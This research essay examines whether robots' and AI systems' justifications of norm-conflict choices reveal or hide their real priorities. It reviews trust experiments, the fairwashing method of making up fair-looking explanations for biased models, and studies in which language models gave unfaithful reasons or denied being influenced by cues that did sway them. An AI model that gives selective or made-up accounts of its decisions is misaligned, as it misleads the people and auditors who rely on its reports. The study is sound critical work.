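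The main difficulty is that different axioms can justify different outcomes. Suppose two people rank three options in the order A, B, C, and a third person ranks them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A should win alone by the Condorcet principle. The Borda rule, which is also supported by respectable axioms, gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so A and B tie with 4 points each.

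Boixel and Endriss examined all 216 ways in which three voters can rank three options. In 204 of these, one option beat each of the others by a majority, and their program could not justify any other result. For 168 of the 204, it could justify that winner without using the Condorcet principle, which shows that people can sometimes reach the same verdict from different premises. The agreement is partly due to the small scale. With three voters and three options, a single voting rule satisfies all seven axioms in the form they used, while in larger elections some of these axioms conflict. Boixel and Endriss also suggest that a group could rank the axioms by their appeal and choose the outcome that the best set supports, but the group would then have to defend that ranking.

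Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it was. The 2020 program took 5 to 30 minutes to find every minimal justification for one result in a three-voter election. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) describes a method fast enough for decisions of practical interest.

### Appealing to moral truth

If there are moral truths and a robot's ranking of priorities matches them, the ranking is correct whether or not anyone accepts it. The thieving robot's priorities would be wrong even if its owner and the whole town approved. But people have no agreed way to find out which ranking is true, and a designer's claim that a ranking is true does not make it true.

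Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with Cake or Death, a toy problem that David Abel and colleagues devised. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. A "true" ethical utility function determines the answer, but the agent can learn about it only indirectly. Baking the cake earns a reward of 1 in one state of the world, and killing the people earns 3 in the other. The agent's best policy is to ask which is ethical and act on the answer. Knoks and Slavkovik credit the design with at least having a moral standard. But if we take it literally, killing three people is the morally best act in the second state merely because the designers assigned it a reward of 3.

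A defender of moral truth can answer that we don't need a complete theory to know that stealing glasses to finish an errand is wrong. Utilitarians and Kantians will agree about that, and agreement between such different theories is better evidence than one group's opinion. Such agreement is less helpful in hard conflicts, where the theories tend to diverge. The most workable test there is probably whether everyone the ranking affects could accept it, including the people it disadvantages, but even a ranking that passes could be mistaken.

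### Counting and ranking are moral choices

People who agree on every norm may still disagree about how to combine them. The Narrator counts each violation as one and uses ranked values only to break ties, and both choices need a defence.

Counting violations equally gives every norm the same weight, which is a substantive claim about their importance, even if it seems neutral because designers don't have to invent weights. For a self-driving car, it would make failing to stop for pedestrians no worse than rolling past a stop sign. The result also depends on how the norms are written. If the designers split "head towards a safe place" into "leave the danger area" and "approach a shelter", a taxi that did neither would commit two violations instead of one, although safety would be no more important than before.

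*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) criticises an even cruder method, in which an agent in an emergency compares plans only by their length and ignores how many rules each plan breaks and how serious the breaches are. It proposes assigning penalties to breaches and having the agent prefer the plan with the lowest penalty. This lets designers distinguish grave breaches from trivial ones, but somebody must then defend the size of each penalty.

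An agent must also choose how to act when it is uncertain. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) describes an agent that weights its norms and assumes the worst case when it does not know a relevant fact. In one example, moving right might violate a norm of weight 2, while not moving right will certainly violate one of weight 1. The agent does not move right, whatever the fact turns out to be. The argument for this policy is that assuming the best case is unrealistic, and averaging is unjustified because the possibilities may not be equally likely. That is reasonable when nobody knows the odds. But if the worse violation is known to be very unlikely, the agent commits a certain wrong to avoid a remote one, and whoever is wronged could fairly object.

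Neufeld and van Berkel defend using values to break ties by comparing it to a judge consulting the spirit of the law, meaning the values the law aims to promote. In the approaches they draw on, values come in only when the norms alone cannot resolve a conflict. The comparison supports using values as a last step, but it does not support counting violations first, because a judge who faces two conflicting statutes does not normally decide the case by counting how many provisions each side would breach.

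A fixed ranking of values or rules creates a different problem, because which one matters more can depend on the situation. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) cites the British philosopher W. D. Ross's view that moral duties, like pro tanto reasons, can be outweighed in a given situation. For example, the duty to keep a promise is outweighed when keeping it would mean failing to avert a serious accident. Knoks and Slavkovik object on similar grounds to a learning system that ranks its values once and for all. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

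The honest shopping robot is open to this objection too. Under its priorities, no amount of shopping can outweigh a theft, so it would leave an adrenaline injector on the shelf if it had no money and its owner were dying of an allergic reaction. The ranking that gave the right answer about glasses gives the wrong one here. Langley says researchers still have to work out how to handle norms whose importance varies with the situation.

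### How much justification does a machine owe?

Langley's side can reasonably reply that once people have agreed on a set of norms, a machine may owe them no justification beyond consistency with those norms. We expect a judge to show that a sentence follows from the law, and we leave the defence of the law to legislators. Lecture notes on Rawls from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the example of baseball, where a batter cannot sensibly ask for a fourth strike, and anyone who thinks three are too few has to argue for changing the rule. Similarly, people who doubt a robot's ranking should question whoever set it. It may also be safer if the robot does not reopen the question itself, because a robot that set aside its norms whenever it judged this best would have the kind of discretion that worried Rawls in the officials who could telish people.

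This is a persuasive account of what to require of the machine, but it depends on an agreement that often does not exist. Nearly everyone accepts that a carer should keep medical details private and should help in an emergency. Few people have considered how many breaches of privacy are as bad as one failure to help, yet the care robot's weights of 3 and 10 imply an answer. People would have to agree on those numbers and on the decision to add them up. Where they do not, the robot can still show that it worked as its designers intended, but the designers must provide the rest of the justification. The thieving robot could meet every requirement that Langley's side sets for a machine by reporting its ranking accurately, and the shopkeeper would still have a complaint against the person who set that ranking.

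## Do justifications change how people judge a robot that broke a norm?

A justification may improve people's opinion of a robot even if it fails to show that the robot's priorities are sound. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, tested whether it does in three experiments with 3,596 participants. They start from the problem that when norms conflict, some people will disapprove whichever norm a robot breaks. Designers can still influence how people respond by choosing how the robot answers objections.

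Phillips and Malle compare justifications with "mere explanations". In their usage, a robot that explains its action says why it acted, and a robot that justifies its action also says which norms and values the action upheld. The care robot might explain its disclosure by saying, "He asked me what was wrong with her, and I had her record." It might justify the disclosure by saying, "He was helping her in an emergency, and people who help in an emergency should have the facts they need."

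Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did. They worked even when the robot's action directly contradicted the observer's moral view. Phillips and Malle replicated and generalised the result across the three experiments.

Their definition is easier to satisfy than the philosophers' notion of a full justification, because the robot only has to name the norm it kept. The care robot's sentence about emergencies would count as a justification even if the robot didn't mention confidentiality.

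### Blaming the act, crediting the robot

Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular act that broke the norm and, at the same time, appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. On this reading, the daughter can still think that the robot should have kept her mother's diabetes private, but trust it more after hearing that it spoke to help someone in danger.

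That would be a sensible response. Until the robot answers, the daughter does not know whether its speech unit malfunctioned, whether it recites medical records to anyone who asks, or whether it broke confidentiality for something important. The justification, if true, rules out the first two possibilities, which are more alarming than the third. People treat one another the same way. A patient who would have preferred surgery may well stay with a doctor who advised against it, if the doctor clearly considered the patient's chances and comfort.

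But the inference depends on the justification being true. A robot that played a recorded sentence about emergencies after every disclosure would give the daughter the same answer but deserve none of the credit. The inference also generalizes from one decision. This is risky even when the robot's answer is accurate, because priorities that work well in one case can fail in another, as the shopping robot's would with the adrenaline injector.

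Phillips and Malle's result is evidence that justifications win back trust. In summarising their experiments, they don't mention any justifications that were false or that rested on badly ordered priorities, so the result isn't evidence that people can tell when a robot deserves that trust.

### Other readings of the effect

The justifications may simply have persuaded some people that the robot acted rightly, which would explain why disapproval fell. The result under moral disagreement suggests that persuasion is not the full explanation, since people who still think the robot chose wrongly have not been persuaded that it was right. But they may disagree less strongly than before. The daughter might go from thinking the disclosure outrageous to thinking it a mistake, and that small change could both lower her blame and raise her trust, without any separate judgment about the robot's competence.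 Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people how far they would trust the robot with an unrelated decision. If people credit it with general competence, their trust should extend to that decision too.

Wording could also explain the difference. In the user test of the shopping robot, wording affected trust, so a justification might raise trust simply because it reads better than the explanation it is compared with.

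*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, an earlier series of studies, gives some reason to doubt that mentioning any value at all is enough to make a robot seem decent. It identified five frames for explaining what a social robot does: the robot acts to advance itself, to advance others, to do what is good, to do what is logical, or to do what is normal. The studies then varied the frame a robot used to explain morally ambiguous behaviour. When people saw the robot on video, the frame had no significant effect on their moral judgments or trust. When the robot was in the same room, the effects were still limited, though people held it less responsible for behaviour involving liberty and oppression when it appealed to what is normal.

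The appeal to goodness did not work better than the appeal to self-interest, which suggests that morally appealing language is not enough. But both appeals were broad, whereas Phillips and Malle's justifications identify norms and values that the particular action upheld, and people may respond to that connection. A direct test would have the robot cite a respectable value that its action did nothing to serve. If trust recovered as well as when the action did serve the cited value, the connection would not matter.

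People may expect an account from anyone who breaks a norm and think better of a robot that gives one. This simpler social hypothesis cannot explain why justifications outperformed explanations, because an explanation is also an account.

### When the robot's priority endangers the listener

The participants in Phillips and Malle's experiments were observers, but those in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) suffered the consequences of the choice themselves. In that study, 44 students carried out two military reconnaissance missions in a virtual environment resembling a first-person shooter. Each student followed a partner who was supposed to detect explosives and lead the way round them. The partner was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. An experimenter in the next room controlled both.

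Partway through each mission, an explosion a few metres ahead startled the student but did no harm. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had given bad advice and said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had recommended the quickest route "because we had to keep moving", and that it knew this was dangerous but they were losing time.

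The students rated three aspects of the partner's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5: ability (competence at the task), benevolence (acting in the student's interest), and integrity (being honest and holding to acceptable principles).

| Partner's account and aspect rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
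| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The account of the choice is at least a partial justification. It cites a real aim of the mission, to inspect the area quickly as well as thoroughly, and acknowledges the danger. It restored some of the partner's perceived ability, did not significantly change its perceived integrity, and further lowered its perceived benevolence. The account of the error improved all three. Students also liked the partner less when it had made a choice than when it had made a mistake. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot.

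This gives at most weak support to half of Phillips and Malle's reading. The students gave the partner some credit for competence while holding its choice against it, but perceived ability recovered just as well when the partner blamed a weak sensor, so stating a priority earned no special credit. Kox and colleagues also ran no mission in which the partner kept silent, so perceived ability might have recovered anyway as the mission went on. The difference in benevolence, 2.7 against 3.8, is harder to dismiss, since the two missions differed only in the partner's account. Students could have heard the admission of failure as an apology, which may explain part of the difference, since the account of the choice contained nothing similar.

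This justification may have done worse than those of Phillips and Malle for two reasons. Few people would consider saving time as important as a companion's safety, so the students may not have seen the partner's reason as a defence at all. The students were also the people in danger, whereas an observer can admire a hard decision without being harmed by it. Similarly, the daughter may forgive the care robot more readily than her mother does, because it is the mother's diagnosis that the neighbour now knows.

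Kox and colleagues point out that a fall in trust can be the right response, because people's trust should match what their partner is like. In the game's story, the students learned that their partner would trade their safety for speed, and they rated it less benevolent. A designer who measured only recovered trust would call that justification a failure, although the students learned something they needed to know from it.

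### Justifications that are hard to believe

A reason that people would accept from another person may sound absurd from a robot. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied this in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, though with a strange offer rather than a norm conflict. They asked 292 Americans to imagine meeting either a person or a small humanoid robot called Nao during a walk. The stranger offered them a cookie from a container, saying the cookies were left over from a meal with friends. In half of the versions, the stranger also promised to pay them two dollars for eating it.

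Participants rated how plausible it was that such a stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. Participants who found the story less plausible suspected bad intentions more, trusted the stranger less and were less willing to eat the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues call the imagined dangers and hidden motives "phantom costs".

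They distinguish sufficient accounts from plausible ones. An account is sufficient if it is good enough to justify the offer, and plausible if people can believe it coming from whoever gives it. The same distinction applies to broken norms. Suppose the care robot told the daughter, "I would have wanted someone to do the same for my own mother." This might be sufficient coming from a nurse, but it is not believable coming from a robot, and the daughter might wonder why the manufacturer had programmed the robot to say it.

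The causal claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Lebrun and colleagues measured the story's plausibility with a single question instead of varying it independently. They asked that question after participants had decided about the cookie and rated the stranger's intentions, so people who already felt suspicious may have rated the story as less plausible. The averages also fit poorly with a simple causal account. Participants found the robot's story far less plausible than the person's, but they placed about as much moral trust in the robot as in the person, and more trust in its performance. If an implausible story were enough to destroy trust, they should have trusted the robot less. Perhaps people suspect robots of fewer selfish motives to begin with, and the two effects cancelled out.

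The robot's story about its meal is the most obviously false statement people judged in these experiments, since they know that robots don't eat. If a robot falsely claimed to have weighed a patient's privacy, people's general knowledge of robots would not help them recognize the claim as false.

### Moral advice with and without an argument

If people are influenced by a machine's reasons, then removing those reasons should reduce its influence. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with 1,269 participants from a US online panel. Participants considered a version of the trolley problem in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would kill him but stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before judging whether pushing him was right, they read a short exchange in which someone asked whether to sacrifice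 one life for five and received an answer.

ChatGPT generated the answers in December 2022, when it still produced arguments for either side. By the experiment in May 2023, it identified the dilemma and no longer took a side. Krügel and colleagues used one answer in favour of the sacrifice and one against. They either kept the several sentences of argument or deleted them, leaving only the recommendation, and they attributed the answer either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the percentage of participants in each group who thought pushing the stranger was right.

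| Source and form of the advice | Advised in favour | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference to people's judgments, but the researchers detected no effect of including an argument. When the advice came from ChatGPT, the gap between the two directions was 43 points with an argument and 54 points without one. The groups averaged about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the argument but is unlikely to have missed a large one. No group judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment cannot show how far each recommendation moved people's judgments.

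The argument did make the advice seem more plausible. On a scale from 0 to 6, it raised the average rating of ChatGPT's advice from 3.29 to 3.95 and that of the moral adviser's from 3.12 to 3.76. But although it added several sentences to the advice, it had no detectable effect on people's moral verdicts. High ratings for a justification are therefore poor evidence that it changed anyone's verdict.

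Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant, that any recommendation offers a way out, and that people afterwards tell themselves they followed it because it was plausible. Their evidence for the last step is that, among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same advice came from a moral adviser. They interpret this as people making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority. People may well have rationalised, but this comparison does not establish it, because it includes only followers. If people are warier of a chatbot, those who follow it anyway will tend to be those whom its advice impressed. The difference was smaller among all participants, at about 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 among followers of advice that came with an argument.

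The experiment does not contradict Phillips and Malle's, because it measured something else. People facing a dilemma have to give an answer and may welcome any help. They don't have that pressure when they judge a robot that has already broken a norm, and they may examine its reasons more closely.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) points in the opposite direction from Krügel and colleagues' experiment, although in both studies people had to answer the dilemmas themselves. It adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave answers after hearing a unanimous majority give the wrong one. In the study, 165 people in Russia responded aloud to 18 moral dilemmas. For 12 of these, three groups first heard an answer that went against accepted moral norms. One group heard it from six confederates on a video call, another from what they took to be an AI system,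 and the third from the AI along with one or two sentences of ethical reasoning. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

By the researchers' measure, participants conformed considerably more to the AI when it gave reasons than when it gave only answers (d = 0.80, p = .001), and about as much as other participants conformed to the human majority. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing justifications for bad choices, and it suggests that a sentence or two of philosophy can make people more likely to go along with such choices.

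The measure of conformity is puzzling, however. Venerina and colleagues scored each person by the distance between the person's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and they treated a small distance as conformity. But they also report that the predicted answers came from the control group, whose views the AI was supposed to oppose. If so, a small distance would indicate resistance to the AI. The finding holds only if that description is mistaken and the scores actually measured closeness to the AI's answers.

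Some of the reasoning was also very weak. One recorded message cited the principle of double effect and stated that whether the action was permissible depended on intent, not outcome. This does not favour either option. If messages like it did increase conformity, they may have done so just by sounding like reasons.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why only one found an effect of reasons. Krügel and colleagues used a single written dilemma and a much larger sample. Venerina and colleagues used a synthetic voice and many dilemmas, and their participants had to answer aloud. The unpopularity of the advice cannot by itself explain the different results, because most people also reject pushing the stranger off the bridge, and a bare recommendation to push him was still highly effective.

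People often say that they would not take moral guidance from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants with a robot adviser questioned its moral authority even when they agreed with its advice. One said, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who followed the advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. These statements may be sincere, but they do not show that the advice had no influence. Krügel and colleagues' participants also attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than to the human-sounding adviser (2.28 against 2.91 out of 6), but its advice influenced them about as much.

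### From ratings to life with a robot

Much of this evidence consists of reactions to short written scenarios. Lebrun and colleagues' questionnaire took about three minutes and Krügel and colleagues' about five. Participants had no history with the machine, did not depend on it and would never meet it again. In the longer experiments, a hidden person steered Kox and colleagues' robot, and another played the recordings for Venerina and colleagues' AI. No machine made any decisions in these experiments, so the reasons participants heard could not have been accurate reports of how a machine had decided.

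Ratings may also fail to predict what people do. The students in Kox and colleagues' study clearly preferred the partner that had made a mistake to the one that had chosen to expose them to danger, but they were not significantly less willing to take the second on another mission. With only 44 students, the study could have missed a real difference. Neither blame ratings nor trust ratings can show whether people who disapprove of a robot less are also slower to correct it.

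These experiments also don't show how well a justification compares with making amends. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after a robot had let people down in an online joint task, and compensation worked best. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whether the robot had shown a lack of competence or of integrity. Neither study included a justification that named the norm the robot had upheld. The care robot could combine justification with amends by defending its disclosure and then asking the neighbour to keep the diagnosis to himself.

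Time could change the effect in either direction. A family might get used to the robot's sentence about emergencies and stop listening to it. Or they might hear it after a fifth disclosure and notice that only one of the earlier four had happened in an emergency. Someone who reads a single scenario has no earlier disclosures to check.

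## Can a persuasive justification hide flawed priorities?

When the shopping robot's priorities were reversed, its owner could see the problem in its answers and object. A justification is more dangerous when the priorities behind it are bad but nothing in it gives people a reason to object.

A persuasive justification can hide flawed priorities in three ways. A true account may reveal too little about the priorities. A selective account may cite norms that the agent did weigh but omit the one that determined the choice. An invented account may fit the choice without describing anything that produced it. Only the invented account is a rationalisation in the full sense, but all three can satisfy listeners while leaving them mistaken about the agent's priorities.

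### One true answer from two different robots

The following example was made up for this report, but it weighs rule violations as Kasenberg and colleagues do. Two shopping robots have the same two rules, one against theft and one against leaving wanted items behind. The rules have the same priority level, so each robot can trade one off against the other. Both robots give leaving an item behind a weight of 1. The lenient robot gives a theft a weight of 1.5, and the strict robot gives it a weight of 100.

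On Monday each robot has money for either the glasses or the watch. On Tuesday the owner wants a charger and a cable, which the shop sells only as a sealed pack, and the robots have no money. Each robot must either commit one theft by taking the pack or leave the owner without two items.

| Action | Cost for the lenient robot | Cost for the strict robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: buy one item and leave the other | 1 | 1 |
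| Monday: buy one item and steal the other | 1.5 | 100 |
| Tuesday: leave the pack | 2 | 2 |
| Tuesday: steal the pack | 1.5 | 100 |

On Monday both robots behave honestly. If the owner asks why they didn't bring everything, both truthfully reply that stealing an item is worse than failing to bring one. On Tuesday the lenient robot steals the pack and the strict robot leaves it.

Monday's choice shows that a theft weighs more than a missing item, but not how much more. Doubling both weights would change no choice, so an observer needs to know their ratio. Refusing to steal one item shows that the ratio is at least 1, and refusing to steal a pack of two shows that it is at least 2. The strict robot would steal a pack of 101 items. A robot whose theft rule took priority over its shopping rule would refuse even that, but nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them in an ordinary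 shop.

The care robot's justification has the same gap. Under its penalties, four breaches of confidentiality outweigh one failure to help. If the robot counted one breach for each person who heard the diagnosis, it would have said nothing had the neighbour come in with three friends. The daughter could not have predicted this from hearing that helping in an emergency matters more than confidentiality.

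Neither robot has concealed anything. Stating the weights would solve the problem here because there are only two. This is less practical for a system with dozens of norms, and a system that learned its priorities may have no list of weights to state.

### Leaving out the norm that decided

Now suppose the robot's manufacturer earns a commission on watches and has added a third, low-weight rule that favours buying them. The robot can afford one item and buys the watch. When the owner asks why it left the glasses behind, it answers that it had money for only one item and that stealing the other would have broken a more important rule.

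Both statements are true, and both rules affected what the robot did. Without the rule against theft, it would have taken the glasses as well. But the two rules it cites would have supported buying the glasses just as strongly. They narrowed the options to two, and the robot chose between those options because of the commission. The owner is unlikely to notice that the answer leaves this out, because it describes a norm conflict and a sensible way of resolving it, as she expects a justification to do.

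Every explanation leaves something out, but an omission misleads when the missing consideration would have changed the listener's verdict. The commission probably would have changed hers. If the robot had instead chosen the watch because it came first on a list, she would lose little by not hearing about it.

Counterfactual explanations allow the same kind of selection. A bank might truthfully tell a woman that it would have lent her the money if her income had been higher, when it would also have lent to a man with her income. Both explanations are true, and the bank chooses which to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies the freedom to choose among valid counterfactuals as an opportunity for manipulation. Someone who tests the bank's explanation with a higher income will find that it holds.

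### Fitting a respectable account afterwards

The clearest demonstration of an invented account comes from research on fairness in automated decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company whose prediction model treats one group worse than another. The people affected complain and demand an explanation. The company does not want to reveal the model, so it manufactures an explanation as follows:

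1. It collects the model's decisions about the people who complained.
2. It searches for short lists of if–then rules that reproduce most of those decisions but treat the groups more equally.
3. It picks a convenient list and presents it as the model's logic.

The search looks for the list with the lowest value of (1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × length. Disagreement is the share of decisions on which the list and the model differ. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, such as predictions of high income. β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the search gives to making the list look fair, and λ penalises long lists.

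Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two real datasets. In each case, the model whose decisions were to be justified was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They measured fidelity, the share of decisions on which the substitute agreed with the forest. Among the lists at most half as unfair as the forest, they chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| | Adult Income | ProPublica Recidivism |
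|---|---|---|
| Data | 32,561 people in the 1994 US census | 6,167 offenders in Florida, 2013–14 |
| Prediction | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Whether a person reoffends within two years |
| Groups compared | By gender | By race |
| Unfairness of the original | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the substitute | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the substitute | 0.908 | 0.748 |

A separate auditing tool ranked the features by how much each contributed to the predictions. Gender ranked second in the original income model and last in its substitute. In the reoffending data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

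The income substitute is the more convincing of the two. The other gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, so a competent auditor should reject it. The income substitute gets only one decision in eleven wrong, and an honest simplification of a complicated model would also make some mistakes.

A single decision is even easier to excuse. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income model had classed as low earners and for whom the most similar people in the data had been treated unequally. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same result as the model and showed no unfairness among the people similar to her. Very many different accounts can match one decision, just as very many different weights for the robots are consistent with Monday's shopping trip.

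The same method could work on norms. Suppose a delivery robot has learned its behaviour from rewards, and its manufacturer searches for a ranking of respectable norms that matches what the robot does. "Safety first, then punctuality" might fit 95% of its choices. If the other 5% were the times it forced wheelchair users off the pavement, the ranking would fit well but hide the most important fact about the robot's behaviour.

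### How hard is fairwashing to detect?

A made-up account of a model's decisions can hold up even when applied to people it was not made for. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four data sets and four types of model. Substitute models with less than half the original's unfairness could still have fidelities above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit default. The substitutes had much the same combination of high fidelity and low unfairness when applied to people whose data had played no part in the search for them.

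The substitutes also fitted other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of decisions agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same excuse. If the same rules fit four differently built models about equally well, their fidelity is no evidence that any of the models works by those rules.

In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proved that some understatement of a model's bias is unavoidable, then proposed a way to detect deliberate understatement. In a made-up case, a model favours 60% of men and 40% of women, and an honest substitute reproduces 90% of its favourable decisions and 90% of its unfavourable ones in both groups. The substitute will favour 58% of men (90% of the 60%, plus 10% of the other 40%) and 42% of women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 even though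 nobody tried to hide it.

The substitute can shrink the gap much further only by making different mistakes about different groups, wrongly favouring more women and wrongly rejecting more men. The detector therefore compares the substitute's errors in the two groups and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set threshold. For one model of reoffending, halving the substitute's apparent unfairness quadrupled this difference.

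Shamsabadi and colleagues also considered a company that knows about the detector and tries to stay below its threshold. For a reoffending model with an unfairness gap of 0.214, a substitute that looked perfectly fair could pass a loose threshold of 0.2. With the threshold at 0.1, the fairest-looking substitute that could pass had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half of its model's unfairness.

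*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* concludes that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing in general. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when anyone can observe the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and does not inspect the model itself.

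Auditors who examine decisions and ignore explanations can also be misled. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, analysed a company that shows the auditor one model and then deploys another, which agrees with the first only on the cases the auditor checked. They proved that the company can always increase the gap in approval rates between two groups by at least (N − B) / s, where N is the number of people whose decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of cases the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. For example, if there are two groups of 1,000 and the first model approves 500 people in each, reversing any of the 500 rejections in one group or the 500 approvals in the other would widen the gap, so N is 1,000. After an audit of 200 cases, the company could still create a gap of at least 80 percentage points. This is a worst case,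 since it assumes the company can alter every unchecked decision at will. In experiments with ordinary models, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation, but larger audits did not eliminate it.

### Do language models' stated reasons track their choices?

A company needs a search algorithm to fairwash a model, but a language model can write a fluent moral justification for almost any choice it makes. ChatGPT, for example, argued for both sides of the trolley problem.

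Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, what a car should do if driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Together, the two choices fit a preference for sparing women, though anyone who had seen only the first answer would have thought the model was following an impartial principle.

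The quality of a model's justification is a poor guide to its priorities. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored the moral explanations of 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. Most adults reason at stage 4, but the models' explanations fell overwhelmingly into stages 5 and 6, the highest. Some models gave these high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. The timing of a justification also seems to matter. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that the reasons models wrote before deciding correlated more strongly with their choices than the reasons they wrote afterwards, which may be because reasons written first can influence the choice.

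A better test is to change what drives a decision and see whether the stated reasons change with it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this by changing how heavily a model weighted the attributes of its options. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of purchase to make. One, called Macbeth, was choosing a flat and cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's five weights at random, from −100 to +100, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 of each character's choices without showing it the weights. They then estimated from new choices which weights the model was using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighted each attribute.

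The reported weights correlated at .54 with the weights the model used. Reports from an untrained copy of GPT-4o correlated at only .10, so the trained model's reports did not come from common sense about what buyers like. The stated priorities had changed along with the real ones, but imperfectly, since a correlation of .54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the reported weights unaccounted for. After the researchers trained the model further on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to .74.

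Cues in a question can also influence a model's choice. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. On average, a cue changed the rate at which a model chose a group by 15 percentage points, while repeating the questions changed it by about 1 point.

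Some cues backfired and pushed the model towards the other group. In a sample of trials, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the question was meant to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected its choice. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Results varied widely between models. On the life-saving questions, GPT-5.2 identified the cue but denied its effect in 83% of these trials, whereas DeepSeek, which had far fewer such trials, admitted the effect in 92%.

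Some of these denials may be true, because the researchers measured the effect over many trials. If a cue raises the rate of saving the young from 50% to 65%, most of the choices to save the young would probably have been the same without it. But the cue did change some choices, and a model that denies its influence four times out of five does little to help a listener identify them.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether a model's explanation mentioned the insertion when it had changed the answer and left it out when it had not. For example, when asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, a model may answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switch to saying Jordan wanted to take credit if the question says Jordan "secretly" stayed late. A faithful explanation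 of the new answer should mention the secrecy. In two small models, the correlation between an insertion influencing the answer and appearing in the explanation started near zero. It rose as high as 0.66 after the researchers rewarded the models for faithful explanations. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but only weakly or not at all to a different kind of influence.

### Error and deception

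To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something false, as a company does when it fairwashes its model. The honest substitute that shrank a 20-point gap to 16 also leaves people with a false impression, but nobody intended it.

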